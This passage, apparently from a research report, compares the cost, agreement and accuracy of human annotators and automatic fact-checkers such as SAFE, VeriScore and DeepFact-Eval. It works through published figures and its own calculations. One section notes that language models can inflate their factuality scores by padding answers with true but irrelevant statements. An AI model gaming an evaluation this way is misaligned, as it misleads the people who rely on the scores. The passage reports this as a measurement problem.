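Niwa and colleagues used a rule to avoid this open-ended searching. When a claim was that something had not been announced, annotators marked it as supported if none of the ten collected pages mentioned an announcement. The rule limits the time per claim, but the label then depends on how good those pages were.

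Other claims need several pieces of evidence. In an example from AVeriTeC's guidelines, checking a claim about a health commissioner's salary required looking up and comparing four salaries: the commissioner's, the governor's, the vice president's and that of US government scientist Anthony Fauci. Depending on the part of the dataset, 19% to 31% of claims required a numerical comparison. Checking one claim like this can take as long as checking four simple ones, a difference that a cost per claim doesn't show.

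Niwa and colleagues excluded all PDF files as evidence because reading documents of dozens of pages would have cost too much. In AVeriTeC, where annotators could use anything on the web, 8% to 12% of the answers came from PDFs. Excluding PDFs saves time but probably leaves some claims unresolved that a patient annotator could have settled.

Even with the source document at hand, a check can be slow if the annotator has to examine a whole text. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) compares two ways to label errors in summaries. For one older dataset, FRANK, researchers estimated 30 minutes of annotator time per summary. For the paper's own dataset, SummEdits, annotators judged small, isolated edits to a summary. Labeling a new subject area this way cost about $300, but would have cost $6,000 at the rate for FRANK.

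Splitting a complicated claim by hand also takes time. For *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022), researchers paid freelancers $1.75 per political claim to write the questions a fact-checker would need to answer. At the stated rate of about $30 an hour, that is about three and a half minutes per claim (our calculation). The freelancers worked from the finished fact-check and didn't have to verify anything, but they still took slightly longer than Niwa and colleagues' annotators took to reach a verdict.

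### The price of labelling a claim more than once

Min and colleagues limited the cost of repeat labelling by assigning a second annotator to only 10% of the data, enough to measure how often two people agreed. Wang and colleagues had two annotators label every answer. Their figure of 15 to 30 minutes per answer probably refers to one annotator's work, so each answer would have taken 30 to 60 minutes of labour, plus time for discussing disagreements. Wang and colleagues dropped 16 of the 110 answers after annotation had begun.

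AVeriTeC used more people to check difficult claims. If the annotators' verdict didn't match the one in the original fact-check, new annotators searched for evidence and judged the claim again. Disputed claims therefore cost about twice as much as simple ones. The researchers discarded claims whose labels still disagreed after the second round, so part of the €40,835 presumably paid for claims that are not in the dataset.

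Hourly prices differ as well. Malaviya and colleagues paid $15 an hour, and Min and colleagues paid $15 to $25. For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), annotators received $2 per machine-written paragraph and took 3 to 5 minutes over each, which we calculate as $24 to $40 an hour. Niwa and colleagues' contract works out at almost $50 an hour, but that is what the company charged, which presumably included management and profit, so it isn't comparable with a freelancer's pay.

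These differences explain why checking a claim in JSFactCheckBench cost about 64 times as much as checking a fact in Min and colleagues' biographies ($7.50 compared with about 12 cents). Using the middle of Min and colleagues' pay range, we calculate that each JSFactCheckBench judgment took 8.5 times as long, each hour of work cost 2.5 times as much, and three annotators, rather than one, judged each claim. Multiplying these three factors gives 64, but only the first is related to how hard the claims were to check.

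Recruitment and training add costs that a price per claim may leave out. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), which describes a later competition with new test claims, reports that only 12 of 34 trained candidates qualified. The WebGPT researchers gave contractors a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. They also completed about 100 comparisons themselves to measure how often the contractors agreed with them. At 10 minutes each, that is about 17 hours of a researcher's time (our calculation). A large project can spread such costs over many thousands of labels, but in a small one they may be as high as the cost of the labelling.

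### From one claim to a whole project

Min and colleagues estimated that having people check the 6,500 biographies in their larger evaluation would have cost $26,000, and they used an automatic checker instead. At JSFactCheckBench's price of $85 per answer, checking 6,500 answers would cost about $550,000. Automatic checking is far cheaper, at over 20 US cents for a whole article from some inexpensive models, according to *VEX-Bench* (2026).

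Checking even one long report is expensive. We calculate that one annotator would need seven hours, at a cost of $350, to check a 2,000-word report with about 140 claims if the web pages were already collected. Three annotators would cost $1,050. If the annotator had to find the evidence, each claim would take nine minutes and the whole report 21 hours.

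## How accurate are people when they do check?

Most datasets come with an agreement rate, the share of claims to which two annotators gave the same label. Few come with an accuracy rate, because researchers can only measure accuracy on claims whose correct labels they already know. The two rates can differ because both annotators can make the same mistake. Suppose two annotators check five claims about Ilse Varnholt, the invented botanist, against the reference work. The entry on Varnholt mentions the gold medal, but the date of the medal appears only in a list of prizewinners at the back, and neither annotator looks there.

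| Claim | Correct label | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varnholt was born in 1891 | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| Varnholt described eleven species of alpine moss | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Varnholt won the medal in 1934 | Not supported | Supported | Supported |
| Varnholt moved to Oslo | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Varnholt ran the herbarium until her death | Not supported | Supported | Not supported |

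The annotators agree on four out of five claims, or 80%, but both are wrong about the medal. Annotator A is right about 60% of the claims and annotator B about 80%. If they discuss the one claim they disagree on, they will probably correct A's mistake, but nothing prompts them to recheck the medal.

A high agreement rate is good evidence of accuracy only if annotators make their mistakes independently. If each annotator is right with probability a, and there are two possible labels, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

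agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If annotators make mistakes independently and are right more often than not, 90% agreement would mean an accuracy of about 95% (our calculation). Their accuracy would be lower at the same agreement rate if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into three parts:

error = β + ρ + σ

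Here β comes from the claim itself, which may be ambiguous or hard to check, and affects everyone who labels it. The term ρ covers the annotator's lasting traits, such as a lack of medical knowledge, and σ covers passing lapses. Adding annotators helps cancel out ρ and σ but does little about β.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa (κ), or a version of it for larger groups, instead of a plain agreement rate. Kappa corrects for the agreement that annotators would reach by chance:

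κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters when one label is much more common than the other. Two people who each randomly marked 90% of claims as supported would agree 82% of the time. But kappa measures only agreement, so it rises when both annotators make the same mistake.

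Two people checking the same fact sometimes make the same mistake. For *M4FC* (2025), a dataset of real fact-checks, GPT-4o extracted details such as dates and verdicts from fact-checkers' articles, and pairs of crowd workers reviewed the results. A detail counted as wrong only if both workers rejected it. Both rejected almost 14% of the dates given for when a claim was made, the highest share for any type of detail. When the researchers checked the whole test set themselves, they found errors in only 0.7% of the labels. The two figures cover different sets of labels, so comparing them exaggerates the gap, but the researchers concluded that the workers had reported too many errors.

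Annotators can also agree when labelling from one source, even though another source would have led them to a different answer. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) studied claims that reviewers make about scientific papers. Two annotators labelled 300 of these claims and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of about 0.96. Two language models also labelled 800 claims twice, once using the authors' replies to the reviewers and once using the paper itself, and a person settled the models' disagreements. The two sets of labels matched on only 21.9% of the claims, partly because 359 claims were left undetermined using the paper alone, compared with 84 using the replies.

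### Simple biographical facts

Annotators agree most of the time on short facts about people. When Min and colleagues gave some biographies to a second freelancer, the two freelancers agreed 96% of the time for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. If their mistakes were independent, these rates would imply accuracies of about 98%, 95% and 94% (our calculation). These estimates are probably too high, because both freelancers relied on Wikipedia and could easily have missed the same passage.

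Zhao and colleagues had three university students label 786 facts as supported or unsupported, using the whole internet. The students had 40 minutes of training and a practice round of 50 items, which the researchers reviewed with them. All three gave the same label to 685 facts, or 87%. Three people are less likely to all agree than two are, and by our calculation the average pair of students agreed on 91% of the facts, the same as the overall rate that Min and colleagues report. The kappa was 0.77, which implies that a pair would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance.

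Both teams then examined cases where annotators had disagreed and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of the disagreement | Min and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Different interpretations of the fact | 21% | 15% |
| How strictly to judge it | 11% | 35% |
| Subjective or ambiguous statement | 21% | 26% |
| Likely from the source, but not stated there | 16% | – |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% | – |
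| Confusion between two people | 5% | – |
| Plain mistake by an annotator | 21% | 24% |

The first four rows make up about 70% of the disagreements in Min and colleagues' study. In these cases, a reasonable person could have chosen either label. For example, Chadwick Boseman was known as an actor but had produced one music video, so annotators disagreed over whether to call him a producer. Zhao and colleagues' students disagreed about whether Pharaoh Ramesses III had "established the stability of Egypt". He had defended the country against foreign enemies, but it had economic troubles.

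In the examples that the two teams give, people made plain mistakes mostly because they failed to find information. One of Min and colleagues' freelancers missed that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, which Wikipedia mentions in a table in its article on the England team. Some of Zhao and colleagues' students missed an award won by the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla because finding it took a targeted search.

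Plain mistakes of this kind affected about 2% of the facts that Min and colleagues had labelled twice and about 3% of Zhao and colleagues' facts. We calculated these figures from the share of facts in dispute and the share of disputes caused by mistakes. They are minimums, because people who all made the same mistake about a fact would not have disagreed.

In another check, which didn't depend on disagreement, Min and colleagues reviewed 30 facts from PerplexityAI's biographies that annotators had marked as not supported, and found that three of the labels were wrong. With so small a sample, the true share of wrong labels among such facts could plausibly be from 2% to 27% (our calculation). They didn't review facts marked as supported, so the check doesn't measure how many false statements the annotators had accepted.

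### When the majority misses the evidence

Zhao and colleagues used the majority label as the correct answer. This works well when one annotator in three makes a careless mistake, but less well when the evidence is hard to find. If just one student had found Gasalla's award, the majority would have marked a true claim as unsupported.

Niwa and colleagues designed a rule for this problem. If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and the other two answered "not enough information", the claim got the first annotator's label. The majority decided only when some annotators had marked the claim as supported and others as refuted. The drawback is that one annotator who misreads a page can override two who read it correctly.

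Two new annotators relabelled 50 of the claims to check the finished labels, and both agreed with the original label on 94% of those claims. But they received the passage behind each original judgment, so the check tested whether people read the same passage in the same way, not whether the first team had found the right passage.

*VeriTrail* (2025) also could not always rely on the majority label. After a screening test of 42 claims, freelancers labeled claims against a small set of articles. The study kept the majority label for 81% of the claims and used a researcher's label for the rest. The remaining 19% is not an error rate, because it includes claims that had no majority label or needed evidence from outside the articles. In other cases, the freelancers had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions.

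Annotators also tend to agree less as the subject gets more technical. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), pairs of annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field judged scientific claims using a survey paper and search results. Even so, the highest kappa for any field was 0.57, in the life sciences, compared with 0.77 for Zhao and colleagues' biographies.

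### Experts and planted errors

The most direct measurement of expert accuracy is in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which studied research reports, the long, cited documents that some AI systems write after searching the web. The researchers recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each student had to have published at least one first-author paper in the field and reviewed papers by others.

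The students checked reports on their own specialties. Each wrote six research questions, and three AI systems produced reports in response. The student then chose the report from each system that they felt most confident verifying. The researchers sampled 40 claims per report, favouring claims that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Each claim was a full sentence, and students were supposed to mark it as supported only if every part was supported.

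About a quarter of the items were hidden test claims, whose correct labels the researchers already knew. The researchers made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence from the reports. One edit credited each of two papers with the other's finding. Another changed the share of soil bacteria carrying a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. A third changed persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the main factor. For the supported test claims, the researchers chose narrow statements with a citation and confirmed that the cited source backed them.

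The students knew that the work contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to get full pay, which averaged about $30 an hour. The project took more than 400 expert-hours, including work by the researchers' own annotators and later rounds of review. By our calculation, that is at least 25 minutes for each of the 944 claims in the finished dataset.

Without AI help, the students labelled 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly, although they reported high confidence in their answers. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing automatic checkers' verdicts.

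The 61% score comes from a test made up mostly of planted errors, so it doesn't show how often experts are right in general. Of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, 120 were planted errors. Huang and colleagues also describe the mix as four unsupported claims for every supported one. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time, without reading anything, would have scored 80% to 84%. The students scored lower because they accepted many false sentences as true.

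The students missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, by our calculation from the published score. That score, 60.8%, means they judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly. If they were right about all 23 supported claims, they caught 64 of the planted errors (53%), and if they were wrong about all 23, they caught 87 (73%). The number they missed is probably near the top of the range, because the supported claims were easier to confirm.

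Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. The table shows how much the score depends on the mix of claims. We calculated the figures ourselves, and for the students we assumed that natural errors are as easy to notice as planted ones.

| Way of answering | Score on the hidden test claims | Score with 27% unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always "unsupported" | 84% | 27% |
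| Always "supported" | 16% | 73% |
| The students, if they accepted every supported claim | 61% | 87% |
| The students, if they rejected one supported claim in ten | 61% | 81% |

So the same students might have scored above 80% on a more ordinary set of claims while still missing nearly half of the errors. The share of errors caught is more useful than the overall score to someone who wants to know whether a report contains mistakes.

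The planted errors seem to have been real errors. About a month after the main work, the researchers showed the students the hidden claims and explained how they had made them. The students agreed with the intended label in 99.3% of cases, which suggests that they had overlooked the errors earlier.

However, we calculate that only about five students took part, since the test set covers 15 reports and each student chose three. One careless or unusually careful student could have moved the result by several points.

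### Wrong labels in existing benchmarks

If annotators miss evidence, some labels in published datasets must be wrong, and several audits have looked for these errors. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each example pairs a statement with a document, and a label records whether the document supports the statement. Four language models judged every example. The researchers then examined 344 examples by hand. In each of these, at least one model had disagreed with the human label and given reasons that three further AI judges found sound.

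The researchers concluded that 117 of the 1,749 labels (6.7%) were wrong and that another 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. Many of the ambiguous examples depended on missing context or outside knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. The researchers had already filtered out statements that nobody could verify, so these problems remained in the cleaner part of the data. Annotators had the document in front of them, so the wrong labels came from misreading it, not from a failed search.

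The auditors found the cases hard too. They spent about four minutes on each, and two of them initially agreed on only 52.4% of the cases. They reviewed 171 cases again to find out whether they had disagreed because of ambiguity or their own mistakes. The 6.7% is probably an undercount, because the auditors would not have seen a wrong label that all four models agreed with.

Huang and colleagues audited three older benchmarks in a similar way, by reviewing labels that their own automatic checker disagreed with. On a sample of 200 claims from one of these, Wang and colleagues' Factcheck-Bench, a set of ChatGPT answers, the checker matched 82.0% of the labels. After the researchers reviewed the 36 disputed labels, the checker's estimated accuracy rose to 93.0%.

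Some of the original labels were clearly wrong. For example, annotators had marked as false the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. Other disputes came from ambiguous wording. The convenience store chain Lawson dates from 1975 in Japan, but the brand began in the United States in 1939, so the label for "first established in 1975" depends on whether the claim refers to the Japanese chain or the original brand.

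The increase from 82.0% to 93.0% implies that about 22 of the 200 labels, or 11%, were wrong or debatable (our calculation). The exact number is uncertain because the same paper's appendix attributes 32 of the 36 disputes to problems with the labels, which would put the checker's accuracy at 98%.

This kind of audit can only raise the checker's score, because the researchers did not review the 164 labels that the checker had matched. The checker and the annotators may have made the same mistake on some of them. If 5% of those labels were wrong, the checker's accuracy would be about 89% instead of 93% (our calculation). The researchers who relabelled the disputed claims had also built the checker.

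Outside experts took part in the other two audits. On SciFact, a dataset of claims checked against the abstracts of scientific papers, the audit raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. In 12 of the 29 disputes, the abstract did not back up the original label. For instance, annotators had marked as supported the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it did not rule out a link for a rare one. In the other 17 disputes, experts compared the two sides' reasons without knowing which side had given them. They could decide only ten cases and favoured the checker in four of those.

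On ExpertQA, Malaviya and colleagues' dataset of answers judged by specialists, the checker disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Experts relabelled 30 of the disputed claims without seeing the original label or the checker's verdict, and agreed with the checker on 28. They could use search engines and AI tools, so they may have shared some of the checker's mistakes. The sample contained equal numbers of claims that the original specialists had called definitely correct and definitely incorrect, so the result doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset.

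Some labels were right when annotators recorded them but later went out of date. One SciFact claim holds that medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) don't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract supported it, but a 2024 study with a longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Niwa and colleagues therefore attach a reference date to every label. Answers to 46% of their questions could change over time.

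### Fatigue and slight mismatches of expertise

Before recruiting the PhD students, Huang and colleagues ran a pilot with their own annotators and noticed that even a small change of subject made checking slower and less reliable. A specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning struggled with a report on systems that retrieve documents before answering, and vice versa, although both topics belong to the same branch of AI. Some annotators had also fallen behind on a subject after moving to another. In other pilot checks, professors, despite their broader knowledge, often paid less attention to fine detail than PhD students did.

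When a second annotator's expertise was slightly off the topic, they often deferred to the first, which raised the agreement rate without making the labels more accurate.

The annotators in the pilot also concentrated less well after the first several claims in a session. Huang and colleagues therefore sampled claims instead of checking whole reports, and built a tool that let people stop and resume later. Even with these aids and reports matched to their specialties, the students still scored 60.8%.

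These observations all come from the pilot, and the researchers give no error rates for them. The main study didn't compare rested students with tired ones, or close matches of expertise with looser ones, so it doesn't show how much either problem contributed to the score. Chew and colleagues also list fatigue, distraction and hunger among the reasons a capable annotator might label the same claim differently on two occasions, but that part of their work is a conceptual model illustrated with invented examples.

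Other studies measured inattention and inconsistency, but not their causes. In *M4FC*, 33 of the 79 crowd workers failed more than five of 15 attention checks, and the researchers excluded them. When Huang and colleagues asked their students to relabel the ordinary claims after about a month, the students repeated their earlier decision 92.7% of the time. They could see the automatic checkers' verdicts and reasons while relabeling, and would probably have been less consistent without them.

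## Do automatic checkers with web search do better than human annotators?

In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its automatic checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), was usually right when it disagreed with human annotators, and that it cost about a twentieth as much. The researchers called this "superhuman" performance. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported an objection from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who doubted that the annotators set a high standard. In later experiments SAFE did fairly well on biographies but badly on research reports, where a checker that read whole documents was far more accurate.

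### How SAFE checks an answer

Google DeepMind used SAFE, an automatic fact-checker, to score 13 language models on LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers. In SAFE, a language model does everything except the web search. Zhao and colleagues describe the steps and ran SAFE on their own set of biographies. One, about the Brazilian actor Jonathan Haagensen, includes the statement that *City of God*, a film he appeared in, received four Academy Award nominations.

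SAFE first splits the biography into atomic facts, and a fact such as "the film received four Academy Award nominations" can lose its context. The model then makes each fact self-contained, for example by replacing "the film" with *City of God*. Next it decides whether each fact is relevant to the request, and SAFE leaves irrelevant facts out of the score.

For each remaining fact, the model writes five Google queries by default, and SAFE collects the top three results for each. The model then decides whether the fact is supported, using only the short extracts that Google shows under each link. At about 44 facts per biography, that is roughly 220 searches per answer (our calculation).

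The relevance test is the most disputed step. Zhao and colleagues left it out of their own checker because it was slow and expensive and wrongly removed relevant facts. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with their own relevance filter in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. Two people reviewed a sample of the filter's decisions and judged it correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

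Leaving out the relevance test also has a drawback, because a model can raise its score by padding an answer with true but irrelevant statements. Amatya and colleagues scored several versions of a small language model with VeriScore, which has no such test. For each version that wrote long answers, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained padding. Filtering out the padding lowered factual precision by 4 to 7 percentage points for biographies and by 11 to 15 points for answers to more general questions.

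### What the 72% agreement rate implies

SAFE's labels matched the human labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If those 100 cases were typical, SAFE was right and the annotators were wrong on about 21% of all the facts, and the reverse was true of at most 7%. The difference between the two is SAFE's lead:

lead = 0.28 × (0.76 − 0.24) ≈ 0.15

By our calculation, SAFE was at least 15 percentage points more accurate than the annotators. The lead would be larger if SAFE and the annotators were both wrong in some of the other 24 cases, which could happen if there were more than two possible labels. With only 100 cases, the 76% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the lead could plausibly be between 10 and 19 points.

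SAFE's overall accuracy can't be calculated from these figures, because the sample left out the 72% of facts on which SAFE and the annotators agreed, and some of those shared labels may have been wrong. The table shows the accuracy we calculated for SAFE and for the annotators under different assumptions about the shared labels. We also assumed that the annotators were right in all 24 cases where SAFE wasn't judged correct.

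| Share of agreed labels that were right | SAFE's accuracy | Annotators' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93% | 79% |
| 90% | 86% | 72% |
| 80% | 79% | 64% |

SAFE leads by the same amount in every row, but a checker that is right 93% of the time is much more useful than one that is right 79% of the time.

### Gary Marcus's objection

Marcus suggested that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and compared this to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. In his view, a fair test would compare SAFE with real fact-checkers.

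VentureBeat's article doesn't identify the annotators, but the human labels very probably came from Min and colleagues' study, in which three AI systems were asked for biographies of 183 people. If every system had answered every request, the study would contain about 18,600 facts, and somewhat fewer if some had refused (our calculation). That is close to the 16,000 facts in SAFE's comparison.

If so, "underpaid crowd worker" is a poor description, because those freelancers had fact-checking experience and earned $15 to $25 an hour. But they could use only Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. The two could therefore disagree about a true fact missing from Wikipedia even if the freelancer made no mistake.

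Two results help to estimate how often this happened. Min and colleagues searched the web themselves and found support for 10% of a small sample of facts that the freelancers had marked as not supported. Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies written by their own models and found that the subject's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Factual precision fell by about 20 points, from around 35% with web search. By our calculation, web search therefore supported roughly a quarter of the claims that the article didn't.

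Wikipedia did not support about 27% of the facts in Min and colleagues' biographies (our calculation from the published averages). If web search would have supported between a tenth and a quarter of these, the choice of source accounts for about 3 to 7 points of the 28-point disagreement. Lage and Ostermann explain that the freelancers skipped any fact they judged irrelevant. SAFE may have judged relevance differently, which could account for some of the remaining disagreement.

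Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile. Where two freelancers had labelled the same facts, they agreed on 91%. Yet if SAFE was right in 76% of its disagreements with the freelancers, they must have been wrong about at least 21% of all the facts. To be wrong that often and still agree 91% of the time, both freelancers would have had to give the same wrong label to about 17% of the facts, by our calculation, and gaps in Wikipedia explain less than half of that. The 100 sampled disagreements may have been unrepresentative, or whoever reviewed them may have applied a different standard of support from the freelancers.

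So Marcus was probably wrong about the annotators' background and pay, but the comparison still doesn't show that SAFE is better than a fact-checker who can use any source and has enough time.

Marcus's suggestion that crowd workers are easy to beat has better support. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation (2026)* compared language models, crowd workers and other human coders on general text-labelling tasks from 14 papers, with 20 texts per paper. In 11 of the 14 papers, the models' labels were closer than the crowd workers' to those of the other coders. Average agreement with those coders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers. These tasks weren't fact-checking, and both scores are low, so the result mainly shows that beating crowd workers doesn't require very accurate labels.

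### A test against people who could search the web

Zhao and colleagues' test avoids the problem with Wikipedia, because their three students could use any source on the internet. The researchers compared the students' majority labels for 18 biographies with the results of three automatic checkers: SAFE, Min and colleagues' FActScore, and their own, BAFE. When Wikipedia doesn't support a fact, BAFE runs one Google search and uses the titles and snippets of the top five results.

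| Checker | Evidence | Match with the students' majority label | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | Snippets from five Google searches per fact | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

These scores overstate how well the checkers did, because most of the facts were true. From the students' agreement rate and their kappa, we calculate that they marked about 76% of the facts as supported. A program that marked every fact as supported would therefore have matched about three quarters of the labels, which is more than FActScore matched and only about 8 points below SAFE.

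The students also agreed with each other more often than SAFE agreed with them, with an average pair of students agreeing 91% of the time. SAFE's agreement with an average student isn't published, but we calculate that it must have been between 80% and 89%, depending on how SAFE labelled the facts the students disagreed on. For BAFE, the range is 85% to 92%, so it may have agreed with a student about as often as another student would. But Zhao and colleagues designed BAFE and chose the test, so other researchers might find a smaller advantage over SAFE.

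SAFE was also slow. We calculate that it took about 39 seconds per fact, almost twice as long as one of Min and colleagues' freelancers, if the time and cost are for the same 18 biographies. SAFE's time is for a single process that checks one fact after another. A developer can run many processes at once, which is much easier than hiring and training more annotators.

SAFE cost about 1.1 cents per fact, roughly a tenth of the freelancers' cost of about 12 cents. Google DeepMind's ratio was a twentieth. The difference between the two ratios could come from different models, different search prices or longer biographies.

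### What search snippets leave out

In Zhao and colleagues' test, BAFE ran one search per fact and beat SAFE, which ran five. Their examples show how extra searches can fail to help when the checker reads only snippets.

One of the facts was that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. SAFE's snippets gave Gasalla's date of birth, profession and best-known films, but didn't mention any particular plays. Some also ended with a note from Google, "Missing: career plays", which means only that those search words did not appear on the page. SAFE marked the fact as unsupported. BAFE had Gasalla's Wikipedia article, which has several paragraphs on a stage career going back to 1964, and marked the fact as supported.

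SAFE also rejected the correct figure of four Academy Award nominations for *City of God*. Its searches kept returning the same snippet from a film database, which began "75 wins & 50 nominations" and then mentioned the Academy Awards. SAFE counted all 50 as Academy Award nominations, though they were for awards of every kind. BAFE's single search returned a Wikipedia snippet that gave the right number.

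In both cases a person would probably have clicked on the link. Snippets work best when a page contains a short phrase that matches the claim, such as a date of birth, and less well when the evidence is spread over several paragraphs or depends on what a number refers to. Song and colleagues noticed a related problem with VeriScore, which also relies on Google results. Searches for long, complicated claims often failed to return the relevant documents.

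These failures mostly lead a checker to reject true claims. It marks a claim as unsupported when it finds nothing, so it rejects many true claims but seldom accepts a false one. The City of God error fits this pattern, although it came from a misreading and not a lack of results.

### Research reports

Claims in research reports are much harder for a checker that relies on snippets, because the evidence may be spread throughout a paper or across several. Huang and colleagues tested a range of automatic checkers on the 621 test claims in DeepFact-Bench, a dataset they built with PhD students. They also built their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, which reads the whole report to understand the claim, then writes up to five search queries and has a language model summarise the documents they return. It then asks follow-up questions about each document to find details the summary left out. If the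 evidence still isn't sufficient, it can search a second time before giving a verdict.

The table compares DeepFact-Eval with four other checkers. All used the language model GPT-4.1 unless the table lists another. FIRE keeps searching until its confidence level is high enough to give a verdict. GPT-Researcher is an AI agent that writes research reports, and Huang and colleagues adapted it to check claims. We used each checker's published accuracy, precision and recall to calculate the share of unsupported claims it caught.

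| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught (calc.) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "supported" (calc.) | 61% | 100% | 0% | – |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | 77% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | 80% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | 59% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89% | 56% | $0.21 |
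| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | 77% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | 80% | – |

SAFE and VeriScore were less accurate than a program that accepts every claim, though they caught about as many unsupported claims as DeepFact-Eval. SAFE also rejected 59% of the supported claims, compared with 12% for DeepFact-Eval. Someone who used SAFE to find errors in a report would have to recheck many rejected claims, most of which would be supported.

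GPT-Researcher made the opposite mistake. It accepted about four out of five unsupported claims, along with nearly every supported one, apparently because it treated a document on a claim's topic as evidence for the claim. Giving it a larger search budget raised the cost from 18 to 28 cents per claim and lowered its accuracy from 69.1% to 68.3%. More searching helped only when the checker also looked for the details that decide whether a claim is true.

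Part of SAFE's low score comes from the scoring method. SAFE labels atomic facts, but DeepFact-Bench has one label for each sentence. Huang and colleagues therefore counted a sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any fact in it. If SAFE accepts each true fact with probability r, and its mistakes are independent, it accepts a fully supported sentence of m facts with probability:

P(sentence accepted) = rᵐ

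In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison of splitting methods, SAFE split each sentence into an average of 3.78 facts. With m at that value, SAFE would accept 41% of supported sentences if it accepted 79% of the individual facts (our calculation). So SAFE's performance on single facts may not have been much worse here than on biographies. But the sentence score is what matters to a reader who wants to know which sentences to trust.

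DeepFact-Eval's score is probably too high, because its verdicts were used to correct the labels. In two of the three rounds of review, the PhD students saw its verdicts and reasons and could change their labels to match. The version with GPT-5 was used in the last of these rounds. The audits of older benchmarks, whose labels it hadn't influenced, give only a wide range for its true accuracy. It matched between 55% and 85% of the original labels, but where the two differed, reviewers often judged DeepFact-Eval to be right.

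The hidden test claims allow a fairer comparison with people because the researchers fixed those labels in advance. SmolAgents, a general-purpose AI agent that can open websites, was right about 73% of them, compared with 61% for the students working alone. We calculated the agent's score from a published breakdown of how often each side was right. No rival checker beat DeepFact-Eval on these claims, so it must have scored at least as well as SmolAgents. But most of the hidden claims were planted errors, so the agent's lead could be quite different on ordinary claims.

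DeepFact-Eval is also much more expensive than SAFE. It costs $1.16 per claim, about a hundred times what SAFE cost per atomic fact in Zhao and colleagues' test, although each DeepFact claim is a whole sentence. Experts cost much more than either. We calculate that their work on DeepFact-Bench cost at least $12.50 per claim, including the later rounds of review, at 25 minutes per claim and $30 an hour. Checking claims in groups of ten lowers DeepFact-Eval's cost to 21 cents per claim, but it then misses almost half of the unsupported claims.

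### Newer comparisons with people

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore with two members of their own team, who independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. The two agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. This doesn't mean that VeriScore was more accurate than either person, because a consensus leaves out or settles the claims that divided the two, which makes it easier to match than one person's labels.

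VeriScore was again much less reliable when it rejected a claim than when it accepted one. On claims where the two researchers agreed, it was correct about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If the same rates hold for the biographies in the study, a model that VeriScore scored at 35% would have a true factual precision of about 57% (our calculation). This correction would affect comparisons between models less if VeriScore wrongly rejects a similar share of each model's claims.

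The checker's results can also change between runs. When Amatya and colleagues reran VeriScore on the same answers, it extracted an identical list of claims for fewer than half of them. Earlier studies show that people also vary in how they split answers into claims, but a developer who runs an automatic checker only once may not notice the variation.

In another test from October 2026, human annotators agreed with each other more than with an AI model. *Truth in Contrast (2026)* used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to label claims in machine-written biographies, and two members of the research team then checked some of the claims with web access. For claims from eight English biographies, the two annotators agreed with each other on 88.1% and with the model on 75.7%. The figures were 88.7% and 85.9% for claims from German biographies, which were translated into English for the annotators, and 100%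 and 83.1% for Hindi.

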